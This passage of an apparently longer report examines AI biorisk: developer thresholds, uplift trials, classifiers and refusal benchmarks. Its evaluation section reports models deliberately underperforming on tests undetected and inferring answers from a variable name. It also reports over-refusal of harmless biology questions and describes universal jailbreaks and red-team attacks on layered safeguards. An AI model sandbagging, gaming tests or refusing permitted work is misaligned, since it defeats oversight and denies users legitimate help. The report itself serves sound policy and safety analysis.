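Anthropic made the first of these cautious decisions. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* recounts that the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, although it was uncertain whether the model had reached the relevant threshold. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI said it was treating the product as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports that the company treated the reasoning version of that model the same way.

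In December 2025, about a month before the town hall, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to "create severe biological harm", as quoted by Transformer. This is probably the best guide to what the company believed when Altman spoke. The wording suggests that OpenAI still doubted its best released model could do what the High threshold describes, five months after it had started to apply that label. Altman's "quite good at bio" was compatible with that doubt, since a model can have extensive knowledge of biology without making novices more able to cause harm.

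During 2026 the harder decisions moved to the upper threshold, CB-2. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then judged that Opus 5 also had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and that it posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5.

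Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, this time relying heavily on the judgement of experts who had worked with the model. They rated its help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4. Of three chemistry experts, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. With so few experts and so much disagreement, replacing one of them could have changed the result.

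The experts' descriptions are more useful than their scores. Anthropic reports that the model was reliable for reviewing the scientific literature but rarely produced a new idea, and kept returning to the same design however people prompted it. Its plans were optimistic, and it played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew enough to question the model caught these errors, but others carried them into their plans, which makes the model much more useful to an expert than to a novice.

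Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with stronger biology safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reprints passages from the system card describing an exercise in which participants had 16 hours, or two working days, to complete a research task with the model's help. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that people working without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

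Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long reviews of system cards, agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed its decision. He also doubted that its methods would catch a dangerous model in advance. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 that its writers knew of dated from May 2026. Outsiders have little way to check a decision based on expert judgement, though Anthropic can reply, perhaps rightly, that no other tool suits the question, since no exam tests whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist.

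Anthropic has also handled doubt inconsistently. When unsure whether models had crossed the lower threshold, CB-1, it has treated them as having crossed it. It was also unsure whether Mythos 5 had crossed the upper threshold, CB-2, but concluded that it had not. It still restricted access to some of the model's research biology capabilities, which reduced the practical difference. But its verdict that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" may not reflect as much caution as its CB-1 decisions.

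OpenAI's reasons for rating Astra below Critical are easier to check, because it published numerical tests of biological design, each with a threshold.

### Biological design tools

A chatbot that answers questions well cannot necessarily design a new organism, and design is the harder part of making one. Specialised AI tools are further along. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models trained on genomes had written complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. The team built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The designs were based on one of the simplest viruses known, and experts selected them and did the laboratory work. The experiment did not show that AI can design the much more complicated viruses that make people ill, or that an amateur could have repeated the work.

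Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and found the results hard to follow. The worry is that people will no longer need expertise once an AI agent, a general model that can use software to carry out a series of steps, operates the tool and explains the results in plain language.

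*2025 in Review*, an account of SecureBio's work (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), reports that AI agents could use protein design tools effectively but were inconsistent on projects with many steps. By September 2026, agents had improved. SecureBio asked them to rebuild biological AI models from the published papers. A version of Astra with its refusals removed reached 83 percent of the original models' performance across six tasks, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could produce designable proteins within SecureBio's limits on time and computing power.

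In April 2026 a team at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a case study in which a non-expert used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to adapt a biological AI model called Evo 2. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, took it as confirmation that coding agents are a major biosecurity risk. That is a strong conclusion to draw from what the newsletter itself calls a small case study. Getting a biological model to run and learn from new data is mostly programming, which is what coding agents do best. Success at that task does not show whether anything the model then produces would work in a living cell.

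OpenAI tested Astra more directly on biology. The company gave the model laboratory data that was unpublished or supplied by outside scientists, and asked it to predict unseen results. One task was to predict which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the real results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. A simple, freely available model scored 0.288, and OpenAI had set its warning threshold at 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, had scored 0.529, so Astra's greater general ability brought no improvement on this task.

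Astra also missed the line on the other three tasks. It scored 0.40 against a line of 0.60 when predicting how small changes affect a human protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 on interactions between viruses and host cells. The fourth task was to forecast how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve over a month. OpenAI admits that the lines were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. With lower lines, the first result might have counted as a pass. The other results fell further short, and together they are fairly good evidence that general models were not yet strong at design in autumn 2026, even with specialised software.

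Developers of general models can monitor who uses them, but most biological design tools are open-source. Transformer reported that RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found no correlation between how openly available a tool was and how much harm someone could do with it.

### From the screen to the laboratory

Even the best of these tests does not establish the claim that matters most for public safety, which is about what people do in laboratories. In one experiment, GPT-5 suggested changes to a routine procedure for copying DNA, scientists tried them and reported the results, and the model revised its advice. After several rounds, the procedure was 79 times as efficient, according to OpenAI. This was impressive help with real laboratory work, but trained scientists did everything by hand, and they would have recognised a spoiled sample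 or a misread instruction. A novice following the same advice might have got no result.

Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk, even though their organisation writes the tests. The tests also cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. Most focus on designing and producing a pathogen, and Götting told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood.

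Test scores can understate a model's ability if the model can tell that it is being tested. It might behave more cautiously than it would with an ordinary user, or deliberately do badly. In experiments that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this in the biology tests. Anthropic, however, found that a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use biology tasks.

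A model can also pick up clues from the test itself. In one of OpenAI's older design tests, each question offered five candidate proteins, only one of which worked, and the testers did not tell the model how many to look for. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from the name of a variable in the test software. OpenAI has retired the test, which by then was probably not measuring skill at biology. Astra scored zero on it, and the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent.

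Finally, the testers are not fully independent of the companies. SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading AI developers, assesses their models before release, and has supplied material that they use to remove dangerous biology from training data. Mueller and Donoughe describe the licences as a way to get the tests used in real decisions. SecureBio also has a multi-year philanthropic grant and government contracts, so no single developer could easily ruin it. It has some reason to avoid offending its customers, but also some reason to find that biology is dangerous, because customers and donors pay for its work out of concern about that danger.

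Developers probably report their scores honestly. OpenAI measured 55.8 percent for Astra on the virology questions and SecureBio measured 57.8 percent, and a company trying to hide its model's abilities would be unlikely to publish a score more than twice the experts' average. Independence matters more in deciding what gets tested and who controls the final text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment for its assessment of how well Mythos 5.2 can do AI research, but it discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. In biology, SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* objects that access varies between developers and that companies often decide for themselves what evaluators may test. No rule requires a developer to act on what evaluators find.

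## What experiments with people show

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, a method borrowed from medicine. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly choose who works with an AI model and who works without one. Both groups get the same task, time and internet access. Because of the random assignment, the groups should be similar in talent and patience, so a large difference in their success probably comes from the AI.

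Researchers can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, because an accident could hurt people and a success would leave someone trained to do it again. They instead use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that such a task must above all be safe, but also hard enough that few people can do it without AI. If most of the group with only internet access succeeds, the model has little room to help and the trial will miss any uplift. A task that almost everyone fails causes the same problem, as happened in the largest trial so far.

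### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial between June and August 2025 and published it the following February as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants could use the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

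The five tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid accurately to producing a harmless virus. The three core tasks together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters cannot explain the result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

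Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, or 5.2 percent. Without AI, five of 76 did, or 6.6 percent.

Most of the smaller results favoured AI. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time, which is just outside the usual 5 percent limit for statistical significance. Among people who attended almost every session, the success rates were 80 percent and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

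Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. Still, it agrees with the step counts, and the trial as a whole is best read as showing a modest benefit.

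The group with AI and the group without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, funded the trial along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. AI companies might prefer a reassuring result, and some of their employees helped with the design and operations. But the researchers registered their main outcome beforehand and assessed it blind, which left little room to adjust the result. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, puts the cost at $1.9 million and says the work took a team of four more than a year.

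### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Four people in the AI group finished, compared with five in the internet group. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order by raising its rate to 7.8 percent. Hong and colleagues had expected much higher rates, 19 percent for the internet group and 40 percent for the AI group, and recruited enough people to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size.

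They later calculated what a trial with so few successes could detect, using odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In the internet group the odds were 5 to 71, or about 0.07. Suppose that AI really doubles them to 0.14. The success rate with AI would then be

0.14 ÷ (1 + 0.14) ≈ 12 percent

which is nine or ten people out of 77. The trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect like that, so it would have missed it almost two times in three. If AI tripled the odds, about 17 percent of the group would finish, or 13 people. The trial would still have missed that about one time in four.

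The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is wide. It runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they had no effect. The interval includes a doubling of the success rate, which would matter a great deal to a security agency.

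A beginner's chance of completing a real weapon project from start to finish would presumably be lower than 6.6 percent, with or without AI. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a single project, and the researchers had simplified some of the work.

### Studies that found uplift

In the earliest controlled studies, from January 2024, participants wrote plans or answered questions. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, reports no significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, and found gains too small to distinguish from chance.

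Later studies have found more, starting with a very small laboratory experiment. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience a routine task with harmless bacteria. Los Alamos funded the study, and OpenAI provided access to its o1 model. Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26 percent of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The paper reports that three of the five people without AI had succeeded after a second attempt, but the results it describes add up to two.

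The researchers called their study a pilot. They think people and laboratories vary too much for uplift studies ever to rely on statistical significance, and would rather watch closely how AI helps or misleads each person. In an early version of the study, a ChatGPT model that could see and talk kept telling participants to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, a mistake that a success rate alone would not reveal. But close observation can't establish how often AI makes the difference between failure and success, which a government needs to know when deciding on safeguards.

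AI has helped novices most clearly with work done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. SecureBio, which wrote several of the tests, conducted the study jointly with Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Novices with AI answered about 17 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 5 percent for those with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 percent and experts scored 22 percent.

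The paper describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their success rate rose about three and a half times. The assignment was also not fully random, since the ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. These faults are minor given the size of the effect. A more serious limitation is that participants could score well by passing on the model's answer. On many of the tests, the models did better alone than when a novice used them.

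One set of tests showed no gain from AI. People with it scored 53 percent, and people without it scored 58 percent. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed the advantage of having a model to find it. The result is hard to interpret because they had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, much of the uplift on such problems comes from finding the right source quickly.

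AI developers also run trials. In 2025 Anthropic paid for one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that one group had only basic internet resources, that others also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* puts the uplift at 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. A developer that wanted to hide a danger would be unlikely to publish these figures, but the groups were so small that one unusually good plan could change them a lot.

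In spring 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no experience with weapons. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's results, reports that average scores on a virology planning task were 0.27 out of 1 without AI and 0.68 with the model working as an agent. Submissions made with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an older model. *CB Threat Models* reports that in a separate trial about a catastrophic attack, no participant produced a plan that the graders judged both much improved by AI and credible to carry out.

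GovAI's case study of Claude Code, which *Five Things* discussed on 3 May 2026, had one participant, an AI engineer with no background in biology who also co-wrote the study. *Five Things* reports that she finished adapting the biological model in one weekend, for about the price of a Nintendo Switch. Nobody attempted the same task without an AI assistant, so it is unclear how much of her success was due to Claude Code and how much to her own skill as a programmer.

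### Why the results differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing these estimates directly because they come from very different kinds of study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the popular label for such studies as its main term because the label specifies neither the design nor what the researchers are measuring.

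The biggest reason the results differ is that some studies tested written plans and others tested laboratory work. Anthropic found that scores more than doubled when people wrote plans with Opus 4, but its 2025 laboratory study of eight people showed no evidence of uplift. A written plan can earn marks for the parts it gets right, while an experiment usually fails if any essential step fails. If only one beginner in ten can manage a particular manual step, good advice about the other steps cannot raise the overall success rate above 10 percent.

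The length of a trial probably matters too. A model's most reliable benefit seems to be speed, so a two-day trial will count a head start as uplift, while an eight-week trial gives people without AI time to catch up. The longer trial is the better guide to how much AI would help an attacker who has months to spare, and the shorter one shows what it offers somebody in a hurry.

Safeguards also differed between the studies, but refusals cannot account for much of the gap between the written and practical results. Anthropic removed safeguards for its 2025 planning trial, which found large uplift, while Active Site's study did not find large uplift even though its models had no classifiers. Most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues used ordinary models, and about 90 percent showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

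The apparent uplift was larger in the bench trial at Los Alamos than in the one at Active Site, even though Los Alamos used o1, which was older than most of the models at Active Site. The age of the models therefore does not explain the difference. Luck, an easier task and help from staff are more plausible reasons.

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than a competing model, Kimi K3, did. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, and the result is weak evidence that it would not. The trial did not measure how much either model adds to an internet search. Still, it is striking that most novices scored zero on a planning task,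 even with models from late 2026.

### Whether novices or trained people gain more

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist was more likely than an untrained person to build a weapon with AI. When Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from their models, the models generally sped up the experts' research but confused novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily and partly by leaving out detail.

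Hong and colleagues add that a trained person knows what to ask and can fit a good suggestion into ongoing work. OpenAI's 2024 study is consistent with this. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists gained 0.88 points from GPT-4 and the students gained 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant.

People who worry about novices can point to the much larger gains in the study by Zhang and colleagues. They can also cite Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The Active Site trial gives this argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with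 only the internet. However, very few completed all the core tasks, so foundational skills were still a serious obstacle.

Part of the disagreement is about whether "gain more" means a relative or an absolute gain. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and a trained biologist's from 20 to 30 percent. The novice has the larger relative gain, but the biologist has a far larger absolute gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar point about governments with weapons programmes, which may get little relative uplift because they are already capable, but could do more with a modest improvement.

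On this evidence, novices gain more in relative terms on written tests, but trained people probably get closer to a working result. Nobody knows whether this holds in the lab, because Active Site and Los Alamos both recruited beginners. According to METR, trials with experts are harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new, and the work needs closer oversight. The lack of expert trials matters for Altman's warning about new pathogens, because creating them takes trained people.

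### What the 2025 trial implies for newer models

The success rate that Active Site measured for beginners without AI should remain useful for years, but its rate for beginners with AI has aged much faster because the trial used models from mid-2025.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, looked at one of the core tasks, which began with choices participants could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen their materials correctly but only 12 finished the task, so lack of manual skill looked like the obvious cause.

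According to the notebooks, many of those failures had a different cause. In their last attempts, 27 people in the AI group used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. Models had often given bad advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which beginners tend to ask.

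Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had received a correct plan and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who avoided the model's mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and better planning might have helped less with the others.

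Users may also get better at using AI. In the AI group, 40 percent of participants never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped a model diagnose the problem. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so practice alone might not produce much greater uplift.

The 2025 result therefore does not show that the models of late 2026 are harmless when beginners use them. Their higher exam scores do not show that they are dangerous either, since the models in the trial had already outscored most virologists on written tests. Newer models probably help beginners more in the lab, because at least some of the earlier failures came from bad advice that these models no longer give, but nobody will know how much more until someone repeats the trial with them.

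METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper exams that developers use at each release. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, so the results would usually arrive after the models were already in use. METR thinks that may be tolerable when a company can tighten a model's safeguards later. If a release can't be reversed, as with an open-weight model, a trial that finished six months afterwards would be too late.

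## How well access limits and filters hold

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers and vet people for trusted access. They also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban users. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model can reveal less of it.

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, only that last measure still helps, because the user can undo the refusal training. A determined user may also be able to fill some of the gaps in the model's knowledge. Blocking could therefore fail, as Altman warned, either because people defeat the filters on protected models or because they no longer need those models.

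### The safeguards on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the company protected the first product it treated as High in biology. OpenAI and its outside advisers worked through how someone might misuse a known virus, and concluded that the person would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. The design depends on this assumption, since prolonged questioning would give the company many chances to notice. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran agrees that this makes detection feasible. The plan covered novices and experts working with known threats, but not the new pathogens that Altman mentioned at the town hall.

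OpenAI trained the model to refuse any help with weapons, to give only general answers about risky dual-use work, and to explain basic biology freely. Testers with relevant doctorates then tried to get forbidden information from it. The model responded safely to 87.9 percent of their hardest prompts, compared with 77.9 percent for the older o4-mini.

Because training alone let some dangerous answers through, two programs also check conversations. A fast classifier passes anything related to biology to a slower monitor, which determines whether the user may see the answer. The classifier caught 96 percent of biology content (its recall), and 74 percent of what it flagged was biology (its precision). The monitor was tested on deliberately difficult examples, including some that an earlier version had misclassified. It caught 84 percent of the dangerous ones, and 65 percent of its alarms were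 correct. Its precision is probably lower in everyday use, because dangerous requests are much rarer there than in a test set.

If each layer fails independently of the others, a dangerous answer would get past both programs about 20 percent of the time (1 − 0.96 × 0.838), and past the model's training as well about 2.4 percent of the time (0.121 × 0.196). Someone who kept trying would eventually get an answer but would almost certainly set off an alarm first, because the chance that five dangerous exchanges would all escape both programs would be about 0.03 percent (0.196^5).

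The design relies heavily on account bans. OpenAI tested its enforcement process on two days of its own testers' traffic, and the reviewers banned every active tester.

In practice, the layers do not fail independently. A universal jailbreak gets past safeguards for many different requests, and someone who has one might defeat every layer repeatedly without setting off an alarm. OpenAI focused its work on preventing universal jailbreaks, but acknowledged that people might still find new ones after release.

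### What testers found

Sixteen experts with doctorates attacked early versions of ChatGPT Agent's safeguards and sent OpenAI 179 sets of conversations. In 16 of those sets, the model's help exceeded the company's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI says it fixed each problem before release or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three weaknesses that defeated some layers of the safeguards but not all. It judged ChatGPT Agent more resilient than the other models it had tested in a similar way, but warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning.

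The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did better, finding seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all seven and called the institute's work thorough. The institute could read OpenAI's policy and the monitor's private reasoning, advantages a criminal would lack. Still, it may not have found every attack, and OpenAI can patch only those it knows about.

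OpenAI describes the institute's testing as continuous and not tied to any one launch. The company also pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in biology, and by July 2026 it had doubled the reward to $50,000, according to *Five Things*. The increase suggests that OpenAI thought there were still jailbreaks to find.

OpenAI also tested whether the protected product helped novices much. People with technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons, one with ordinary internet resources and the other with ChatGPT Agent as well. On one topic, the average score was 44.7 percent without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5 percent with it. On the other, it was 37.8 percent without and 36.9 percent with. These results are mildly reassuring, but OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect. An hour is also very short compared with the weeks or months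 of probing the company expects from a real attacker.

Skilled testers have beaten the filters at the leading companies, but with a lot of effort and sometimes with inside information, and the companies have repaired the faults. None of this supports a strong version of Altman's claim, that these filters are about to collapse. The evidence is much weaker on how well they would hold up against a patient, well-funded team that keeps its discoveries to itself.

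### How often models refuse

Developers choose their own tests, so a company's figures are hard to compare with a competitor's. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on the same questions. The SecureBio team wrote 398 questions that it thought models should refuse to answer for ordinary users and 144 that it thought they should answer. The second group included harmless questions about sensitive subjects, to identify models that refuse anything that sounds alarming.

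Refusal rates for the first group ranged from 5.6 percent to 96.4 percent. Anthropic's larger models were the strictest, and eight of them refused more than 90 percent. Most of OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 models refused between about two-thirds and three-quarters. But most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous theme, which the team did not name for safety reasons. That theme accounted for more than 40 percent of the mistakes by the four strictest models.

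Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most dangerous questions, also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, while most models answered at least 98 percent of those. Its mistakes were mostly on questions near the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so it was not refusing to discuss biology in general.

The safeguards also changed without a new model release. The team repeated the test on four leading models in July, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, apparently because Google had switched on a filter around the model, and it still answered almost all the harmless questions. GPT-5.5's rate had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68 percent. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. Gemini's improvement shows that a developer can make a model much safer without making it much less useful. But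 a government relying on a May test of GPT-5.5 would have overestimated the model's refusal rate by July.

These percentages measure how closely each model follows SecureBio's view of what to refuse. Of the 398 questions, 149 are about legitimate research that someone could exploit, and a developer might reasonably allow some of those. The team asked each question directly, in English and without follow-up, so a jailbreak might still work on a model with a high score. The team also did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model with a low score might not be much help to an attacker.

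### Fable, Mythos and trusted access

A company can sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic has done this since June 2026, most recently with Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which biomedical and cybersecurity organisations must apply to use. Life scientists go through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Supervision continues after vetting, since Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety.

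Users of the public version lose very little outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

Filters restrict biologists far more. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the first Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. When the classifier flags a question, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers it. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these handovers by about 85 percent in its own tests, mostly to the benefit of people with health questions, students and doctors. Fable still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admitted that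 Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

The 85 percent figure measures roughly how much less often Fable inconveniences innocent users. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no recall figure like the ones OpenAI published for ChatGPT Agent, so outsiders don't know how often Fable misses a dangerous request.

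OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Under the plan it announced with ChatGPT Agent, vetted customers get detailed answers about dual-use biology, but the model still refuses to help with weapons. OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation and what they want to do. These checks should keep out most novices. They are less useful against the disgruntled virologist whom many biosecurity experts fear more, because that person works at a real institution. Marshall and colleagues point out that intentions are harder to verify than identity, and that users may share their credentials.

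### Open-weight models

The open-weight models that Marshall and colleagues tested were all in the lower half of the refusal rankings. The strictest of them, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1 percent of the dangerous questions. Reflection's Beam, released later, refused 64.6 percent, the second-highest rate among the 13 models Reflection compared, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. These rates describe open-weight models only before anyone tampers with them.

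Marshall and colleagues also examined "model shopping", in which a user takes a refused question to another model. The least cautious model in their study answered 95.2 percent of the dangerous questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 97.5 percent. An attacker can therefore find a willing model easily, but finding one that also gives good answers is harder, because the most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight.

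The gap in ability between open and closed models is therefore crucial. The research group Epoch AI, which Marshall and colleagues cite, estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, according to Transformer, as quoted in *Five Things*. Neither figure is for biology, where the gap could be smaller or larger.

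The overall gap had become small by July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world for general ability, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some commentators concluded that the gap had closed, but the newsletter's author thought it was still closing, and Transformer described K3 as clearly not at the frontier.

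The lag gives a rough date for Altman's "much longer". OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025. If open models were four to seven months behind, they would have matched that product's general ability between November 2025 and February 2026, a period that includes Altman's warning in late January. With the same lag, open models would match Claude Mythos 5, the model that Anthropic found hardest to place below its upper threshold, between October 2026 and January 2027.

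This calculation assumes that the gap is the same in biology as in general ability and that it has stayed constant. It also estimates only when a model that a cautious company would want to protect will arrive, and one that makes attacks much easier may come well after that. Most of the novices who used Kimi K3 in Reflection's trial scored zero. Open models have probably already made some of the leading companies' filters irrelevant, at least for requests that last year's best models could handle. It is much less clear whether that has put any attacker closer to a weapon.

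Transformer expects China to restrict open releases once models become seriously dangerous. *Five Things* doubts that the Chinese government is looking for the same kinds of danger as Britain and America. If Transformer is right, blocking could last longer than the calculation implies, but it would depend on a Chinese government decision that OpenAI cannot influence.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

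The most promising protection for open models is to train them without the most dangerous material, because the gaps in a model's knowledge remain after someone downloads it. Marshall and colleagues think this material is a tiny fraction of biology. They recommend that developers remove the most hazardous topics from training data entirely, and let verified scientists use models trained on the less hazardous ones.

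The approach is harder to apply to biological design tools, which can infer some of what developers leave out of the training data. *Five Things* describes three studies from July 2026. A Czech team hid parts of known proteins from a model called ESM3, which filled in the missing parts very well. The researchers said this raised questions about how much a developer would have to remove. A team at the University of Texas at Austin found that Evo, a model trained on genomes, had learned about properties of viruses from ordinary DNA, and that it learned more with further training on pathogen data, most of which is public. The third project built a tool to find worrying sequences that a search by name would miss, for developers to filter out. *Five Things* notes that the tool might also be useful to an attacker.

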